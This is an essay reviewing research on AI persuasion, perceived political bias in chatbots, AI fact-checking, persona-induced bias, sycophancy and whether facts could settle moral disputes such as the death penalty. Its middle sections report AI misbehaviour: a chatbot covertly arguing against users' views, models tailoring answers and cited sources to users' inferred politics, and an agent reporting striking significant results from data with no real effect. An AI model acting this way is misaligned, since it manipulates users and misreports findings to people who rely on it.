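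The AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This is compatible with the conspiracy experiment, in which shorter replies did no harm, because those replies still averaged nearly 200 words, enough to include plenty of evidence.

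### How long the effects last and how often they occur

Changes in political positions fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs. In the 2025 experiments on policy issues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

One possible reason is that refuting someone's evidence for a conspiracy theory removes their reason for believing it, and they may rarely hear a new one, whereas people often hear new arguments about taxes or immigration. Researchers have not tested this explanation.

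A larger limitation is that few people have long political conversations with a chatbot unless someone pays them to. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

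Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. Those who did see its arguments changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark contains far less evidence. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily, whereas questions about abortion and immigration together made up less than half a percent of conversations.

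These results are more relevant to secret manipulation than to correction. Many people start the conversation themselves by asking a chatbot whether a claim is true. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Politics was among the most common subjects.

### A neutral source or a partisan one?

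People seem to treat AI as a fairly neutral source until someone links it to a political side. They then trust it less if it seems to be on the other side, but they don't ignore it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether ChatGPT could change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject. One such belief, that tax cuts pay for themselves, resembles a claim that had produced a backfire effect in Nyhan and Reifler's experiments. ChatGPT tried to persuade each person of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

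Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with it. The warning affected Democrats and Republicans similarly. Everyone had a persuasive conversation, so the fall that would have happened without one was not measured. People who give a high rating once often give a lower one the next time, so some of the fall in both the warned and unwarned groups may have happened without ChatGPT. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of ChatGPT's real influence.

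People who saw the warning also wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than simple distrust, which might have led people to write less. But a person with good reason to doubt a source may also question it more closely, so we can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right.

In two experiments from July 2026, with 705 participants in total, chatbots given different political leanings checked news headlines. The chatbots changed how much participants trusted the headlines, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. A perceived political difference mattered only when the chatbot confirmed a true headline that was far from the participant's politics. It did not affect how well the chatbots reduced trust in false headlines. Participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong.

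Studies comparing AI with human fact-checkers have found different results for conservatives. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Progressives doubted false news more after an AI fact-check than after a human one, while conservatives responded about equally to both. The title is therefore a little misleading, because these results don't show that AI fact-checks failed with conservatives.

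Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found a clearer benefit among Republicans. About 1,450 of them saw invented social media posts endorsing statements Trump had actually made, most of which were false. Labels from an AI reduced reactions, comments and reposts on the false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers.

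Timing could explain some of the disagreement, because the smaller study used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The studies also measured different things, and a Republican who decides not to repost a false claim may still believe it.

Evidence from the social media platform X suggests that people are starting to see particular AI systems as partisan. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by these systems made beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do. But participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

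Republicans who chose Grok could still get answers they disliked, since both systems were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. But the choice of system could affect what people came to believe, because the two agreed on only 53% of the posts they both checked. In 14% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

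## Would a better-informed AI be free of the same bias?

When Grok calls a claim true and Perplexity calls it false, at least one is wrong. If such mistakes came only from ignorance, a better-informed system would make fewer of them, and the remaining ones would favour neither side. But language models learn from what people write, and people's factual claims may follow their values, so knowing more may not remove the bias. Kahan's explanation of why people conform doesn't apply directly to an AI, which has no party to expel it and no colleagues to shun it.

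### Do experts' findings follow their politics?

Scientific papers are among the best material a model can learn from, but researchers have political views too. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same survey data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

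The unadjusted differences were small. Pro-immigration teams found an average effect of immigration on support for social programmes of 0.014, moderate teams −0.008 and anti-immigration teams −0.019. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085, roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Five choices about method accounted for about two-thirds of this larger gap. One was whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants lived in a country or by net migration each year.

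Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object that the result depends on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines left four teams each alone in a category. A regression that adjusts for discipline can't use such teams to estimate the effect of ideology, so 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they also found no significant effect in any of 81 alternative analyses.

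Breznau and Borjas (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that none of this warrants changing their conclusions. They add that their critics have re-examined more than ten studies and declared every one fragile, which might indicate a bias of its own. That may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the four teams belonged in the comparison. A finding that disappears when four of the 71 teams are excluded is weak evidence that ideology shaped the results. It would be just as wrong to conclude that ideology had no effect, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

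If researchers' politics do affect their findings, reading more of their work would not necessarily make an AI less biased. Borjas and Breznau write in City Journal that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones. Averaging many studies does not cancel out errors that run in the same direction, so a model that had learned from the whole of a slanted literature would reproduce the slant with great confidence.

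The evidence from judges is more encouraging about expertise. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, tested 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public, and found that both groups divided along cultural lines over climate change and legalising marijuana. The researchers then asked both groups to apply laws to invented cases. In one case, a police officer had alerted a family-counselling centre, and participants decided whether this broke a law on disclosure. Some read that the centre supported abortion rights, and others that it opposed abortion.

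Kahan and colleagues found that when the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians among the public said the officer had broken the law. The two groups diverged when the centre opposed abortion. The answers of the judges and of 217 lawyers showed no such link to their values. A sample of 284 law students was almost as biased as the public.

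The judges resisted the bias on legal questions, but on climate change they were as divided as other people with their values. Kahan and colleagues credit the professional judgement that lawyers acquire through training and practice, although people who become judges may have been less biased from the start. The cases were also hypothetical, and 253 judges are too few to rule out a small effect. If professional judgement is the explanation, knowing a lot won't protect an AI from bias unless it also has the habit of applying the same standard to both sides.

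### Giving a model a political identity

Developers and users often tell a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, or persona. In 2025, Saloni Dash and colleagues gave personas to eight models and tested them on tasks from research on humans, including judging numerical evidence about gun control. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to judge this evidence correctly when the right answer fit the persona's politics. Personas also made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Typical effects were smaller than these maximums. Instructions meant to remove the bias did little to reduce it.

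*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without personas. It repeated four experiments in which people formed opinions on subjects such as oil drilling, fracking and tax cuts. The original researchers had encouraged some participants to side with their party, for instance by warning them that they would have to justify their party loyalty, and had asked others to be even-handed. These instructions affected the models differently from people. Averaged over the experiments, the correlation between a model's answers and the human participants' answers never exceeded 0.42, and for most models it was below 0.3.

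The two results are compatible because a reminder of party membership can't have its usual effect on a model that has no party, while a persona gives it one. A model that plays a Republican or a Democrat may be predicting what such a person would write, including their mistakes. That would not be motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it, because prediction doesn't require a motive to reach a particular conclusion, but the mistakes would still mislead a user who relied on the answer.

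Pate and colleagues showed only that the answers of models without personas didn't follow the human pattern, not that those models are unbiased. Several models also left so many questions unanswered that the researchers couldn't score them on every experiment, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was missing from all four comparisons of opinions.

Both studies tested models that are now old. Dash and colleagues used models released by mid-2025, and Pate and colleagues mostly used small, cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such delays are normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared.

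Greater capability alone might make the problem worse. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models take a political quiz as 200,000 different personas. Larger models were better at playing people with varied politics. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the quiz's ideological map, compared with between 14% and 35% for the smallest.

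### The immigration data again

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the same kind of survey data that the 71 human teams used to AI agents, which are models that can write and run their own code. Some agents had a persona that believed immigration strengthens support for the welfare state, and others had one that believed the opposite. All had instructions to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

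The agents' findings followed their assigned beliefs. The gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the one Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes.

In the first round, agents on both sides got nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. When a simple analysis suggested that immigration reduced support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent blamed other differences between countries and added controls for them. Adding controls is good practice, but the agent's bias affected when it thought to add them. The students in the 1979 death penalty study similarly made sensible criticisms of the evidence they disliked. An independent AI reviewer found no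 serious error in 86% of the reports from this and three similar experiments, so a reader would have had trouble spotting the bias.

These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with that model and two newer ones. The last column gives the two sides' average difference in the z-statistic, which measures a result's strength relative to its uncertainty. A negative number means agents leaned towards their assigned beliefs.

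| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 |

The newer models no longer showed the political bias, but they were still biased toward striking results. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding from simulated data with no real effects, it reported a statistically significant one for 97 of 99 datasets. An analyst who chose the test in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time.

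In another test, a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The model reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to think the government should support the unemployed, a result the client probably would not have wanted. It chose this result because it had "the clearest negative estimate". It used the same analysis in 13 of 20 repeated runs, and in 11 of 20 when the client was anti-immigration.

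This is the best evidence so far that newer models can ignore an assigned political identity when they analyse data. But it covers only two models and one question, and a persona is only one way politics can influence an answer.

### How far do models lean?

Models may also have a political slant without any persona. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured this by showing Americans the models' answers to contentious questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and asking whether the answers were slanted. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a round that covered models available in late summer 2025. In that round, people rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They rated Grok the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, has campaigned against "woke" AI. Republicans saw the most slant, but even Democrats thought three of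 the five models leaned left.

For a slightly later audit, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and got more mixed results. Most of those that answered still leaned left. On one quiz, Grok had moved to the right since an earlier test, but the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, which may be a sensible policy but doesn't show whether their answers to ordinary questions are slanted.

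The audit also included Arya, a chatbot that the conservative social network Gab built to be right-wing. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but when the researchers asked each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions. A chatbot's score on a single run of a quiz therefore does not reliably predict how it will answer next time.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by recording its internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. One pattern of activity separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones very accurately, and strengthening or removing it changed the politics of what the model wrote. According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the further training that makes such a model behave neutrally leaves this partisan structure intact.

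Any system that understands American politics has to recognise which side a sentence comes from, as a historian does, so having such a structure isn't in itself a bias. Tam's experiments show that manipulating this structure can influence the model's writing, but they don't show how far the structure distorts ordinary factual answers.

### Slant or accuracy?

A left-leaning answer on whether to abolish the death penalty isn't a factual error, since the question depends largely on values. Factual questions are harder to judge, because the evidence may favour one side.

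In 2024, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, so that it learns to produce answers with higher scores. The reward models in the study also tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The slant was strong on climate and energy, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

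Many of the political statements were about what governments should do, which facts alone don't settle, so the result doesn't establish that the truth leans left. The reward models may have learned that true statements tend to sound like textbooks, and then favoured political statements written in a similar style. They may also have kept a slant from the language models they were built on. The experiment showed that training for truthfulness and training for political balance can conflict, but it didn't show which of these explanations was right.

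Balance is a bad test of accuracy. Suppose an AI checks 100 popular claims from the right, of which 60 are false, and 100 from the left, of which 40 are false. A perfect fact-checker would reject 60 claims from the right and 40 from the left, and would look biased to anyone who expected equal numbers. One that rejected 50 from each side would look fair, but it would accept at least ten false claims from the right and reject at least ten true ones from the left.

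Garrett and Bond found that the most widely shared falsehoods in their six-month study tended to favour the right. We therefore can't tell whether Grok and Perplexity were biased from the fact that they rejected more posts from Republican-leaning accounts. A better test would compare their mistakes. An AI is biased if it rejects true claims from the right more often than true claims from the left, or accepts falsehoods from the left more often than falsehoods from the right, regardless of how many posts it rejects from each side.

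Such a test needs claims that people on both sides can check without relying on the AI. That is possible for last year's unemployment rate, but much harder for the effects of immigration. On some questions the accurate answer is that nobody knows. An AI answer that executions don't deter murder would go beyond the National Research Council's conclusion, as Nebraska's bishops did, and many readers would mistake the overstatement for expert opinion.

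Hall argues that models should set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Gemini showed the danger of always staying neutral in February 2024, when it gave no answer on whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. But people also disagree politically about which questions the evidence has settled, so they would still disagree about when a model should state a conclusion.

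### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model can be accurate in general and still give particular people the answers they want, which researchers call sycophancy. *Poli-Bias* (2026) defines political sycophancy as a shift in a model's analysis towards the user's political identity while the facts and the task stay the same.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with an opinion the user has stated and guessing their opinion from their identity. A model does the first when it agrees with a user who calls gun laws useless. It does the second when a user mentions only being a Republican and it gives more sceptical answers about gun laws, since it must have inferred what Republicans like to hear. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a model can be more prone to one of these behaviours than the other.

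A likely explanation is that developers train models using people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. This gives the model something like the incentive of Kahan's refinery worker, who gets on better with his colleagues if he shares their view of climate change. Unlike the worker, who has to fit in with only one group, a model can agree with each user in turn.

Recent models differ a lot in how far they adjust their answers to a user's apparent identity. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this in conversations where the user took on a particular identity, discussed abortion, and then asked about gun control. The answers were scored from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control). Grok's answers averaged 3.08 for users who presented themselves as strongly pro-life and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else, although no view on abortion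 implies a view on guns. Most of the other systems showed no such pattern.

Adaptation can also affect the evidence people see. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models whose stored memory sometimes identified the user as a Republican. When it did, the first three sources they cited shifted to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift was clear for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but could have been due to chance for each of the other four. Identifying the user as a Democrat made little difference, possibly because the models' citations already leaned left.

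Citing different sources to Republicans and Democrats isn't necessarily sycophantic. A Republican may trust a conservative newspaper more, and if it reports the same facts, citing it could help a correction succeed. But it is harmful when the sources make different factual claims, because a Republican and a Democrat could then ask the same question and each get more support for their own side. These experiments measured policy positions and the slant of sources, not how often models change the facts themselves.

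Sycophancy may even account for some of the left-wing slant in audits, if models answer unidentified questioners as they would answer Democrats. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models asked which answer an unidentified questioner would prefer chose the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time. The models' own answers barely changed when the questioner was introduced as an ordinary American or a retiree, but they shifted about 13 times as far when the questioner was introduced as a Republican.

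Sycophantic replies may already be affecting public debate. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, although the tone became less hostile. Comments that were probably written with AI help were more likely than others to echo the post they answered. The researchers had to infer AI use from features such as length and predictability, and they couldn't see users' prompts. Some users may have wanted to agree with the post and asked the AI only to help them say so.

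Users may not reward this behaviour. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found in surveys that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks to answers they considered unslanted. But Brookings cites research in which people tended to prefer models that shared their beliefs. People may value neutrality less when a chatbot tells them they are wrong than when they judge its answer to a general question.

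## Could an AI settle moral disputes by knowing more facts?

Suppose an AI had no political slant and knew more facts than any human. The hopeful argument that it could settle moral disputes has four steps:

1. Much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts.
2. The AI will know the relevant facts better than people do.
3. People will accept what it tells them.
4. Once they accept the same facts, they will reach the same verdict.

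A dispute will end this way only if all four claims are true of it. The death penalty is a good test case because its supporters and opponents argue so much about whether it deters murder.

### Blaming ignorance of the facts

For decades, philosophers have debated whether moral disagreement rests on factual disagreement, mainly because moral disagreement poses a problem for moral realism. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. Realists usually think people can also discover these truths, so we might expect people to agree more over time, as scientists do. Realists therefore need to explain why people still disagree about a great deal.

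Many realists reply that people who seem to disagree about morality often disagree about non-moral facts instead. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of two people who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about which of two switches will do it. David Brink thinks many moral disagreements depend on non-moral facts in this way. Richard Boyd went further in 1988, claiming that agreement on non-moral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about the moral issues that arise in ordinary life. Ralph Wedgwood thinks Aristotle defended some forms of slavery because he believed non-Greeks were mentally so inferior that slavery was in their own interests, which anyone with a modern education can find out is false.

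Enoch is also a realist, but finds it "overwhelmingly unlikely" that getting the facts right would end all moral disagreement. A Nazi who learned more about the physiology of pain would not become a supporter of human rights. Enoch explains moral disagreement more by self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, self-interest easily explains why nearly everyone rejects their conclusion, since people who accepted it would have to give up most of what they own or think of themselves as terrible people. More facts about famine would not remove that motive.

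Most people gain or lose very little from the death penalty, so self-interest explains less of the disagreement about it. If neither ignorance nor self-interest explains a dispute, the two sides may have different values.

### Groups that seem to agree on the facts

In *As a Matter of Fact*, Doris and Stich (2012) answer Boyd with research on attitudes to violence in the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white Southerners have kept a "culture of honour", in which a man has to respond to insults to protect his reputation for strength. They sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar about sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from Southern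 employers were more sympathetic to the killer than those from Northern employers, but replies about the thief were similar in both regions.

Doris and Stich find it hard to imagine a fact that would resolve the disagreement between Northerners and Southerners. Both groups would presumably agree that the dead man had insulted the applicant. A Southerner who learned that the code of honour leads to more killings might give it up or decide that honour is worth the extra deaths.

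The employers may have disagreed less than this suggests. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, notes that critics think the letters may show a difference in willingness to forgive. An employer can think the killing was wrong and still want to give the man a second chance.

Fitzpatrick also describes an unpublished study that Doris and Alexandra Plakias used, in which researchers did ask about factual beliefs. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where the authorities frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to say that framing him was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say that it was right. Yet both groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. They could still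 have disagreed about other facts, such as whether the authorities could keep the frame-up secret.

Fitzpatrick notes that both groups seemed to value individual liberty and social harmony but differed over how to trade one off against the other. This may reassure realists, because it suggests that the groups share some basic values. It gives less support to the argument that knowing more facts could settle moral disputes, since people who agree on the facts and care about the same things can still reach opposite verdicts if they weigh those things differently.

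Disputes among professional philosophers raise the same difficulty. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, explains that some theorists give these disputes special weight because philosophers are trained, know each other's arguments and have thought about the issues for a long time. Utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an action right, and it is hard to think of a missing fact that would settle it. Derek Parfit hoped that philosophers would eventually converge, because secular moral reasoning is relatively young. But the progress he had in mind would come from better moral reasoning, which an AI that only supplied facts would not provide.

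### When the factual dispute is a symptom

Smyth (2019) argues in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* that even when people seem to disagree about facts, this rarely explains their moral disagreement.

Some apparently factual disputes are moral ones. Two people who disagree about whether a fetus is a person may agree about all the biology, because calling something a person usually means that killing it would be seriously wrong. Smyth finds the same thing in the history of prejudice. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews directly, so he can't have thought that they lacked human intelligence. His complaint was that they denied that Jesus was the son of God, which they did, so an AI could not have changed his mind by teaching him biology.

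In other cases the factual dispute is genuine but doesn't cause the moral one. Smyth imagines someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches and says this is because they spread disease. If this person's real motive is disgust, they will probably still want to exterminate cockroaches after seeing evidence that they are harmless. Smyth draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that most moral judgements come from intuition and that people usually find reasons for them afterwards.

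To illustrate how much this could matter, Smyth assumes that 75% of moral beliefs come from intuition and 25% from factual beliefs. If we pick two opposing beliefs at random, both will be intuitive 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and both will rest on facts only 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). In the remaining 38% of cases, only one side's view rests on facts, so correcting the facts may or may not help. These results depend on the assumed 75%, and the multiplication works only if the basis of one side's belief is independent of the basis of the other's. It may not be, because the topic can affect both sides. Both may rely heavily on facts in a dispute about road safety, for example, but not in one about incest.

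Smyth asks readers whether they would change their minds about the death penalty if the other side turned out to be right about deterrence. Smyth expects most would not, because feelings about retribution drive much of the support and compassion probably drives much of the opposition.

Research on moral coherence strengthens this argument, since essays that argued only from moral principle changed people's beliefs about deterrence. If a moral view can produce a factual belief, a factual dispute may result from a moral one. Suppose a woman believes that executions don't deter murder because she thinks executions are wrong. If an AI proved that they do deter it, she would lose a belief that her opposition never depended on. Anyone who only counted how often the two sides disagree about facts would therefore greatly overestimate how much an AI could achieve by correcting factual errors.

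However, a person's moral view can come to depend on a belief that started as a rationalisation. A man who has told his friends for 20 years that executions save lives may find it hard to keep supporting executions once he accepts that they don't. Smyth also writes mainly about core moral beliefs, such as the belief that people of all races are equal. Disputes about everyday policy may depend more on facts, and correcting people's factual beliefs has sometimes changed their views on immigration and public spending.

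### How many murders must an execution prevent?

In a footnote, Smyth accepts that an absurdly large deterrent effect might change people's minds, for example if a single execution prevented all future violent crime. So even people who would ignore a small effect may switch sides if executions saved enough lives.

Suppose Maya supports the death penalty if each execution prevents more than 0.5 murders, while Tom supports it only if each execution prevents more than 5. An AI then discovers the true figure, and both of them believe it:

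| Murders prevented by each execution | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opposes | Opposes |
| 1 | Supports | Opposes |
| 8 | Supports | Supports |

If the figure is 0 or 8, the AI ends their dispute. If it is above 0.5 and no higher than 5, such as 1, they still disagree. Neither is being irrational or resisting the evidence, so keeping the same verdict after a correction is not in itself a sign of bias.

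Before the AI reports, Maya might believe that each execution prevents eight murders, and Tom that it prevents none. Their disagreement then looks entirely factual, because Tom would support the death penalty if he shared Maya's belief, and Maya would oppose it if she shared Tom's. Their disagreement about values becomes clear only when they learn that the true number is one.

Because of their convenient beliefs, neither of them had seen this. Maya never had to say whether she would execute someone to save a single life, and Tom never had to admit that he would accept four murders to avoid one execution. Research on moral coherence suggests that people tend to avoid such admissions. The AI's report may therefore make the argument more uncomfortable without making it shorter, but it would at least let them argue about what actually divides them.

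An uncertain answer can also leave Maya and Tom divided. Suppose the AI concludes that 0 and 8 are equally likely, which gives an average of 4. If they both go by the average, Maya supports the death penalty and Tom opposes it. They would agree if they knew the figure was 0, or if they knew it was 8.

The thresholds may depend partly on facts. Tom may demand a large benefit because he thinks many people the state executes are innocent. If the AI shows that such mistakes are rarer than he feared, his threshold might fall from 5 to 2. That would bring him closer to Maya, but they would still disagree at a figure of 1. Maya's threshold may reflect a view that a murderer's life counts for half as much as a victim's, and no statistic could confirm or refute that.

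Some people think that murderers deserve to die, or that the state must never kill, whatever the effect on crime, so no discovery about deterrence would change their view of the death penalty.

People might also move their thresholds to protect their verdicts. If Tom heard that each execution prevents eight murders, he could decide that he needs ten. Asking people for their thresholds before they see the AI's figure could guard against this. They might find the question hard to answer, but an honest guess would show whether the fact could settle their dispute.

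### Would the AI know, and would people follow?

An AI could know more than any human about most subjects, but some of the facts that matter most in moral disputes, including whether executions deter murder, are hard for anyone to discover. An AI might analyse the records better than the National Research Council did, but it couldn't observe how many murders Texas would have had without executions, and no government will run an experiment that assigns executions at random. The evidence may support only a wide range of estimates that includes both Maya's threshold and Tom's. The AI may also be biased, especially if it learned from slanted research or adjusts its answers to please each user.

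There is more evidence that people will accept the facts than pessimists expected, since written corrections and conversations with chatbots usually make beliefs more accurate.

Corrections change people's moral verdicts less reliably than their factual beliefs. People often accept a correction and keep their position, and the example of Maya and Tom shows that they can do so for good or bad reasons. Chatbots have changed people's political positions, but mostly by arguing for one side.

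### Three things an AI might achieve

Settling a moral dispute could mean reaching the right verdict, getting people to agree on the facts, or getting them to agree on the verdict. An AI could do any one of these without the others. It might work out that the death penalty is wrong but convince nobody. It might get Maya and Tom to agree on the facts but not on the verdict. Or it might get everyone to accept an unjust policy by convincing them of a false claim.

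Research on motivated reasoning is about how people respond to information, so it bears mainly on whether they will agree. It does not show that an AI couldn't reach the right verdict by itself. But to do that, the AI would have to know whether 0.5, 5 or some other number is the right threshold, as well as the facts about crime. If there is a moral truth about the threshold, the AI would have to discover it by moral reasoning, and if there isn't, there is no right verdict to find.

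In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask how far future decision-makers will reach moral agreement that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational". The last condition matters because a person can accept that something is wrong and do nothing about it. In the longer Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, they put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade or compromise between groups with different moral views.

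Robinson (2023) explains in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* why it's hard to say what an AI should do when people disagree morally. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the AI should find out, and it need not respect the mistaken belief. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no truth to find, so the AI should look for a fair compromise. But suppose Emma thinks she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. The AI could apply a moral theory, look for a compromise, or treat each person's opinion as evidence about what is right. Robinson finds that researchers have proposed all three approaches but have said little to justify choosing one over another.

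Maya and Tom's dispute begins like the one about the cinema, but becomes like the one about charity once the AI reports that each execution prevents one murder. Compromise would be difficult. If the AI set a threshold halfway between theirs, each execution would have to prevent more than 2.75 murders. Each prevents only one, so the compromise would rule out executions, which is exactly the policy Tom wanted, and would give Maya nothing.

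### Artificial moral advisors

Some philosophers want AI to advise people on moral questions rather than decide for them. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) base their proposal on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their advisor would also be impartial, unemotional and consistent, but would take each user's own principles and values into account. It might tell a user who wanted to be more altruistic that this means giving away most of their disposable income.

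Such an advisor could help people live up to their principles, but it wouldn't settle disputes between people whose principles differ. With a deterrence figure of 1, it would tell Maya that her principles support the death penalty and Tom that his oppose it. Both would be more consistent but would still disagree.

The proposal sets some limits for every user, such as a rule against advising anyone to kill or steal. Even these limits can favour one side of a dispute. If the rule against killing covered executions, the advisor could never tell Maya to support the death penalty, and whoever wrote the rule would have decided the dispute in Tom's favour.

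Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advice will help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which they have adjusted their general principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit each other. Fitzpatrick thinks a lack of such reflection may explain much of the moral disagreement between cultures, since people absorb the norms of their group and seldom examine them. If so, an AI might do more good by prompting people to reflect than by giving them facts. Smyth doubts this would work, because people begin their reflection with intuitions they got from their culture. Maya and Tom could each reflect for years and settle on a consistent set of beliefs, with a threshold of 0.5 for Maya and 5 for Tom.

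Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that the proposal doesn't fit human psychology because people don't have a fixed set of values to give the advisor. Their moral judgements vary with the situation, how it is described and recent experiences, such as seeing a video of a police killing. A user's settings could therefore be out of date before the user noticed.

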